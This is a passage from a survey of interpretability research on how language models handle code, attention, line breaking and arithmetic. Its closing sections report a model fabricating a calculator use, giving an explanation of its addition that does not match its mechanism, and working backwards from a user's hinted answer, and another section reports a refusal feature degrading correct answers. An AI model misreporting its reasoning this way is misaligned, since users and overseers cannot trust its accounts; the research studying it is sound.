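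Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search altogether by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight from an MLP layer, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had Gemini 3 Flash write short rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". They scored each rule by

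recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

where L_full is the normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 0.75 of the effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 0.25. The rule also can't cover more than half of the text. These are the shares of nonzero weights whose rules reliably passed on new text:

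| Model | Interpretable weights (%) |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6 |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4 |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The comparison favours sparse models somewhat, because removing one weight from a dense model leaves almost no effect to explain. Even in the sparse Python model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description, and describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

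Other researchers have returned to dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a model's existing weights into sparse factors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. If so, researchers may be able to get some of the benefits of sparse training without training a sparse model.

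### Following a chain of assignments

The type circuit needs to look up a variable only once, but finding the value of `z` in the program `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q` takes three steps. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on invented 17-line programs that required up to four such steps and included irrelevant assignments. The model was more than 99.9% accurate.

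To trace the value, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit in a second copy of the program and swapped activity between the two runs. The digit moved along the chain, appearing first at the 8, then at the `b` in `q = b`, then at the `q` in `z = q`, and finally at the end of the program. Different heads between layers 6 and 11 carried it at different stages, though one head in layer 8 served two stages. They also found separate parts of the residual stream for numbers and for variable names. Swapping just the number part changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping just the name part did so in 87%.

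This model also learned a shortcut. Early in training it got only about 12% of answers right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, largely because the model had learned to give the number on the first line, where long chains often begin. The step-by-step mechanism came later and raised accuracy to 99%, but the finished model still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line, moving that number directly to the end of the program within the first two layers. Testing only such programs would reveal the shortcut's circuit but not the general one. The explanation is also incomplete, since in programs with four steps the trace disappeared after the second step.

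This model was trained only on these programs. For models trained on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues cite a study of LLaMA-13B that traced the retrieval of variables' values in arithmetic problems to nine attention heads and one MLP layer. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examined how models handle changes to a described situation, such as two objects swapping places. It found that models update only the affected links between items and look up the result when asked, without rebuilding their representation of the whole scene. The descriptions were in English, but code that reassigns a variable poses a similar problem.

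### Using 9 without writing it

Completing code can also require an intermediate result that should not appear in the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. It must first add 4 and 5, but writing 9 would be wrong.

In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this prompt, the features for "4 + 5" have two opposing effects. By default, they push the model towards writing 9, as they would after a plain sum. They also activate later features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Features representing the type of expression promote the second effect. The model can therefore use the same addition features (described in a later section) whether the sum is the answer or only a step towards it. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph suggests a general strategy, but it covers only one short expression.

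### Planning and improvising in short programs

Longer pieces of code raise the same question as couplets, namely whether a model prepares for a token before writing it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined Gemma-2-2B on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. They count a feature as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

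- The later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes.
- Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

They call it improvisation when a feature that promotes the token matters only just before the model writes it. Of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left the rest undecided, often because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppression produced gibberish. They found no rule for when the model plans, and it could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next. On the carrot couplet, it improvised the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" mattered only just before it wrote that word.

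In one problem, the model had to write code to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. A feature for `sort` was active just before the model began with `digits`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The formula for the nth tetrahedral number is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and they trace the plan to write the "2" back to a feature on the word "find" near the start of the instructions. At that position, the model hasn't read what it has to find, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing a generally useful feature could also meet the second condition, because changing one token often alters everything after it. The count of 13 may therefore be too high.

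Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus features produced the correct answer. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form, but their evidence is a few examples in a small model.

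### The preference for Python

Some behaviour in code may have no compact circuit. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied why code models tend to write Python when the prompt doesn't specify a language. They tested ten open models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters against Rust, C# and PHP. Their measure is

Δ = P(tokens typical of the other language) − P(tokens typical of Python)

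The researchers looked for attention heads and MLP layers where copying in activity from a prompt in the other language could shift Δ towards that language. They counted a set of these components as a circuit only if it outperformed random sets of the same size. Across five base models and three languages, the search succeeded in 1 of 15 cases when it could consider 12 components, and in 6 of 15 when it could consider 40. Only CodeLlama-7B with Rust passed under both limits. A researcher who tried only one limit could have reached a confident conclusion about whether the preference has a location in the model, but that conclusion could have depended on the limit chosen.

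The choice of prompts had an even larger effect. In the main set, a comment named the language just before the model had to begin a function, and Δ differed by about 1.6 between the two languages. On real functions, Δ differed by at most 0.012, because the model was rarely about to write a word that identifies the language. The main prompts therefore largely measure whether a model follows a label. Without labels, the models still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, but much more weakly.

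### From fragments to whole programs

These circuits cover fragments of syntax and short expressions, while deployed models write whole programs. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the sparse models (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if everything goes well, and think people might need automated tools to read them.

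Research on the circuits behind bugs is at an early stage. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct. In one example, a model wrote a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model set the upper limit to `mid` instead of `mid - 1`, so the program could loop forever. Suppressing a single feature, labelled "greedy", produced the correct line, but one repair doesn't establish that the feature causes such errors in general. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) proposes looking for the circuits behind several kinds of defect in code models with about 7 billion parameters, and using the findings to choose repairs, but those experiments have not yet been run.

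## Breaking lines at a fixed width, and the role of attention

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads moved from one token to another, but not why the heads attended where they did, because researchers freeze the attention patterns before calculating the edges. In the Dallas example, this leaves out little of interest. For many other prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that choosing where to attend was the main part of the computation, which made their graphs essentially useless, and they published two examples of this.

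### "Aunt Sally" and the end of the Second World War

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

The likely mechanism is induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 and which also appear in GPT-2's name circuit. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head normally predicts B. This takes two heads in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Here a previous token head would first copy information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head would attend to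 "Sally" because that token carries this information, and copy the name. The interesting computation is all in the attention pattern, so a graph with frozen patterns misses it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that, for this prompt, their method could count as a step backwards.

In the other example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and to the letter itself, but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Looking further by hand, the researchers found three features active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these are crucial. They suspected that the model attends to whichever option has these features, but an attribution graph couldn't confirm this.

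### An attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. Before a head divides its attention, it calculates a score for every position it could attend to:

score = xᵀWy

Here x is the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query side), y is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key side), and W is a matrix fixed by training. Both streams are approximately sums of features, x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and y ≈ Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, where a and b are the features' activities and u and v are their directions. Multiplying out gives

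score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature on the query side with one on the key side and shows how much that pair raises or lowers the score.

Here is an invented example for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", with two features on each side:

| Query side ("Aunt") | Key side ("Sally") | Activities × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
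| "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Aunt" | First name | 2.0 × 2.0 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A name comes next | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A name comes next | First name | 1.0 × 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 |

The score is 4.0, and most of it comes from the first pair. Suppose the text also mentions a cousin called Tom. The "first name" feature is equally active on his name, but the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature is inactive, so his score is 1.6. The softmax function turns scores into shares of attention, so "Sally" gets e^(4.0 − 1.6) ≈ 11 times as much attention as "Tom".

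The sum explains a position's score, but the share of attention that position receives also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge in a graph. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer and they can calculate every head's share of it. However, steps through the MLP layers are then nonlinear, whereas with transcoders they are linear, so those edges may be harder to interpret or may hold only for one prompt.

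### What the pairs revealed

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried the name to the end attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input these heads used to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. In the earlier step, information moved from "Aunt" to "Sally" mainly because a "first name" feature on "Sally" matched a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The researchers did not examine how much the words' positions contribute.

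They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

The earlier suspicion about the war question was largely right. The heads that carried "B" to the answer responded to the "correct answer" features on the key side. They generally tended to attend to such features, and did so more strongly when a query-side feature indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed which answer the model chose. But error nodes hid much of how the model produces these features, so the graph still doesn't fully explain how the model identifies 1945.

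Anthropic researchers used the same approach in preliminary work from November 2025. They wrote 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Harm-detection features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which lowered attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

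Sometimes a model's answer depends on which attention heads carry the information. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, important edges start from rather generic features on "banana", which don't account for the different answers, but different heads carry these edges. Pairs of "banana" and "yellow" features raise the scores of one set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lower the scores of another set, the discordance heads. Pairs with "red" do the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

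One prompt shows only one of a head's uses. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and applied it to the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one behaviour, but don't have a description precise enough to test.

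Another head links this work to the rhyming couplets. It attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the "ea" sound on "gleam" matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then promoted another line break. The head performs induction on sounds, matching a rhyme rather than a repeated word and copying what followed the earlier rhyming word.

### Counting characters without seeing them

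Attention is also central to breaking lines in fixed-width text, a task that is very common in training data. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The likely continuation, "aluminum.", needs ten more characters including the space, so the model starts a new line.

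To break lines at a fixed width, the model has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. A person can see whether the word will fit, but the model receives tokens that aren't labelled with their length, and the limit appears nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

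The count starts from the tokens' first vectors, which contain information about their length. Several heads in the first layer turn this into a running total. For the first s tokens of a line, such a head attends to the previous line break. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. Since a token has about four characters on average, this gives two rough estimates:

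- If the head attends fully to the line break, it promotes a count of about 4s.
- If it no longer attends to the line break at all, it promotes a count of about 4(s + r).

Different heads switch at different points, one of them after about four tokens. They also adjust their estimates when the tokens are longer or shorter than average. A single head estimates the count only roughly, but the sum of several heads is much more precise. The five most important heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and 11 heads from both layers explain 97%.

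### A count that lies on a curve

After the second layer, a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, so the count can be read along one direction in the residual stream. This is consistent with the simplest way to store a count, which would be along a single direction with larger counts further out, but it doesn't show that the model stores it that way.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning that a single number, here the count, gives the position on it.

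The curve is a compromise between placing the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own dimension. It keeps all the vectors at a similar length and bends enough to separate neighbouring counts, although some distant counts end up slightly similar. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. Keeping 42 and 43 far enough apart would require an enormous vector for 150, and normalisation would shrink the difference again. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions.

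The researchers tested whether the model uses this curve by replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count c:

new activity = old activity − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Altering only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing them altogether made predictions much worse where a line break was due and hardly affected them elsewhere. This is good evidence that the six dimensions matter specifically for line breaks.

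### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each earlier line at the line break that ends it and, like the current count, represents it as a position on a curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count by rotating one curve relative to the other.

A circle gives a simplified version. Put the count i at the angle iθ and the width k at the angle kθ, with θ small enough for all the values to fit into one turn. If a head rotates the count by εθ before comparing the two, the score is proportional to

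cos((k − i − ε)θ)

The result of the comparison is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the comparison would multiply i by k, and the result would grow with both instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One boundary head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so it can't reliably distinguish those distances on its own. Other heads in the same layer use different values of ε and respond most to other distances, so the heads' combined output distinguishes the whole range.

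In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. It can add the two vectors, and a flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most influential feature in the graph for "aluminum" combines "say aluminum" with a feature for an approaching boundary, and it promotes a line break and suppresses the word.

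Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They also found that the model doesn't seem to shift probability to the line break from every word too long to fit, which would be a more thorough method.

### Inputs that disrupt the count

To find an input that would disrupt this mechanism, the researchers looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, they attend to the marker `@@` instead. This may be useful because the text to be measured can start after the marker. The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning. The heads attended partly to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break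 properly.

Inserting any odd characters might have had this effect, so the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79. Most sequences lowered it only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, mostly sequences that occur in code, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. The more a sequence drew the heads' attention away, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. As with the long nested lists that caused errors in the sparse Python model, the researchers used the mechanism to predict an unusual failure and then found it in the complete model. The correlation across the 180 sequences is stronger evidence than a single striking example would be.

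### What the curve implies for feature diagrams

In a standard feature diagram, the count appears as a family of ten features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. Two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

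The ten features reproduce the curve closely, but they make the computation look more complicated than it is. If the line width also had ten features, describing one boundary head would require a table of 100 weights, while on the curve the head performs a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax". An accurate diagram can therefore show many small operations where the model performs one simple operation.

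The features are still needed. The researchers first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not expected the model to store the line width only at line breaks. The features led them to the right quantities, but reading sample texts wasn't enough to work out what each feature did, since dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only on text wrapped at known widths. The geometric description then required a variable that the researchers could name and vary, and it is much less obvious how to do this for an abstract concept.

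Dictionaries of different sizes mostly learned features with similar ranges, though some features split according to line width. This is some evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries might keep dividing the curve into ever smaller pieces.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. They found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines. They also compared position features with automatically generated descriptions and found cases where the descriptions failed.

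### Replacing attention with readable parts

Heads can be as hard to label as neurons. Luger and colleagues found that one head involved in measuring line width also does two unrelated jobs. It connects the pieces of long words split by the tokenizer, and the pieces of years such as 1776, which becomes "1" and "776". Among years, it attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, a hypothesis known as attention superposition. Both problems are reasons to replace attention layers with simpler parts, as transcoders do for MLP layers.

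He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced a replacement called Lorsa. It has thousands of small heads per layer, of which only a few are active on each token, and learns to reproduce the original layer's output. Each small head reads one direction w and writes to one fixed direction. Its activity at position i is

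zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(w · xⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is its attention to position j and xⱼ is the stream there. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 are active per token.

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found Lorsa heads for induction on particular words. One of them, for "you", corresponded almost equally to two of the model's original heads. About a quarter of all Lorsa heads were spread over several original heads. This fits attention superposition, but Lorsa is a replacement for the model's attention layers and may divide the computation among heads differently. A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

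Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B combine Lorsa with transcoders. Each attention node comes with a list of the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention, so the graphs also offer an explanation of why a unit attended where it did. Luger and colleagues point out that Lorsa still splits a general behaviour, such as copying any repeated word, across many units, because each unit writes in only one direction. The part of a Lorsa head that determines where it attends also remains complex, because simplifying it made the replacement much less accurate when He and colleagues tried it.

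Other researchers simplify the attention in the model itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that removes all but about 0.4% of the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without increasing their original training loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, these circuits describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues leave the model unchanged and split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few readable parts, such as one for categories of meaning.

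In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (November 2026), nuppal attempts a full replacement of GPT-2 using three kinds of transcoder at every layer, one for queries and keys, one for the values that heads copy, and one for the MLP. The query and key features are trained specifically to reproduce attention, unlike those of Kamath and colleagues, which came from autoencoders trained to reproduce the residual stream. All the heads in a layer share these features, but each feature has a separate output direction for each head. A head's score is the reconstructed query multiplied by the reconstructed key and divided by 8, so it again splits into contributions from pairs of features. With 10 to 20 features active on each side, there are at most about 400 pairs to examine for any two tokens. nuppal aims to start from one behaviour and trace it through features alone. As with any replacement model, the resulting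 circuits would need to be tested on the original.

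## Doing arithmetic and explaining it

Unlike counting the characters in a line, addition requires a model to state an exact answer, and people can ask it how it got there. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path in the model estimates the answer while another works out its last digit. It also considers two other possibilities, that the model memorised the sum or that it used the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry, and then add the tens.

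### An estimate and an exact last digit

Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt `calc: 36+59=`. In simplified form, their graph contains two parallel paths:

- On the approximate path, features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

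The middle feature on each path is a lookup feature. It responds to a particular combination of inputs and leads to a property of their sum, like one entry in an addition table. The model then combines the results of the two paths. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by 3 without affecting the answer. The model also doesn't have to carry a 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes whatever the ones add to the tens.

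The researchers tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values, with attention patterns frozen. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole exact path and left the approximate path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the estimate but not the last digit. This is good evidence that the paths are separate. The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6.

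### Ten thousand sums

Feature labels often rest on a small sample of texts, but for addition the researchers could check every case. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form `calc: a+b=`, with both numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity on the equals sign. They then plotted the results on a square, with one number along each axis and one point for each sum. The shape of the pattern indicates what the feature responds to:

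| Pattern | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel stripes along one axis, ten apart | Last digit of one number | Ends in 9 |
| Broad band along one axis | Approximate size of one number | Near 57 |
| Regular grid of points | Last digits of both numbers | 6 and 9 |
| Blurred patch | Approximate sizes of both numbers | Near 36 and near 60 |
| Parallel diagonal lines | Last digit of the sum | Ends in 5 |
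| Broad diagonal band | Approximate size of the sum | Near 92 |

Within two-digit addition, such a plot completely describes when a feature is active, though it says nothing about other kinds of text.

The plots also raise the question of why lookup features exist at all, when a feature could detect the sum directly. The reason is that a feature, like a neuron, applies a threshold to a sum of separate contributions. If the first number a contributes u(a) and the second number b contributes v(b), then

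input = u(a) + v(b) + constant

Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Its inputs for these two sums have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also exceed its threshold for at least one of those, although neither equals 5. A feature therefore can't detect an exact sum directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

Addition is also one of the few cases in which researchers have gone from a circuit for one prompt to a general one. They selected the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them, which don't depend on the prompt. Within this narrow set, most connections made sense given the plots of the two features they linked. The connections generally ran from features for one number to lookup features, then to features for the sum. Almost no feature represented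 the complete answer until the last few layers.

### The same feature in journals and astronomical tables

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one had started at minute 6. The feature was most active where the model had to predict the minute when the new period ended, which was 45. It was also active in a table of monthly costs that rose by about $9,000 at a time, from $26,880 to $35,820.

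Academic citations are a more common example. When a text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to give the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that five features from their simple addition graphs were active here, and that these combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

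Replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore has the same function in a citation as in a sum. It can also supply an intermediate result, as in the `assert` example. The graphs don't show how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

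### Heuristics and clocks

The plots of all the sums follow earlier work on open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) plotted individual neurons this way for all four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. The model could still calculate correctly when they kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers.

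Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another rule depends on whether the first number is even. Many small contributions together, rather than any single rule, make the answer, 158, the most likely token. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

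Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, more of the rule-following neurons applied than when it got one right, but together they pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer. This contradicted the researchers' suspicion that models make mistakes when too few rules apply.

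Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and described the residual stream at a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activity. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle that repeats after T steps, so this description uses nine terms in all.

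Adding numbers on such circles means adding angles, as on a clock face. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. With T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the same calculation gives 342 degrees, the position of 95.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its activity at the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the logit of the new sum's answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the model's real activity for that number and 3.09 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers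 convert it into logits.

These accounts and the graph for Claude have much in common. Attention brings the numbers together, MLP layers add them, and coarse and repeating signals jointly narrow down the answer. A rule about even numbers is also a repeating pattern, with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as mixtures of a few such waves, and these approximations worked about 75% as well as the real values. Many of the heuristics could therefore be what individual neurons look like when they read from a helix. This doesn't explain some important features in Claude that respond to numbers beginning with 9 or 95, because those numbers don't form a simple repeating pattern.

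Whether any of this counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. The more substantial gap is the step from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. In Claude's graph, lookup features fill the same gap. However, a transcoder can make one smooth operation look like many separate entries, as happened with line widths, so the addition table could partly be a product of the tool. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines. Their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and models that split numbers into single digits must need additional steps.

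### The explanation Claude gives

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers also traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5. But the researchers found no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the estimate. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learning to add by being adjusted until its predictions were right, which didn't require the method people describe.

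So a model's description of a sensible method is weak evidence that it used the method. A single sum can't show how often such mismatches occur, and the graph is incomplete enough that some carrying could have gone undetected. A later section covers whether a false explanation amounts to deception.

The example also has limited relevance to reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as a chain of thought. Claude explained the sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. In a chain of thought, the model continues from the steps it has already written, so a model that first wrote "carry the 1" might well use that 1.

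### Three pieces of written reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only the first was faithful.

In that example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was calculating the square root of 64, and the graph shows the answer coming from features for that calculation.

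In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. This case has the weakest evidence of the three, because their method could have missed a calculation. Even a guess could draw on some knowledge, for example that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

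In the last example, the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. In the graph, features for the 4 in the user's hint combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which lead to the 8 in the output. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a step towards it. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked the number could easily have accepted it.

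### Suppressing features and changing the hint

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in this last graph, and in every case the features further along the path weakened. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8. The result for 4 matters most for the interpretation, because 4 is the user's answer, which a real calculation of the cosine would not use.

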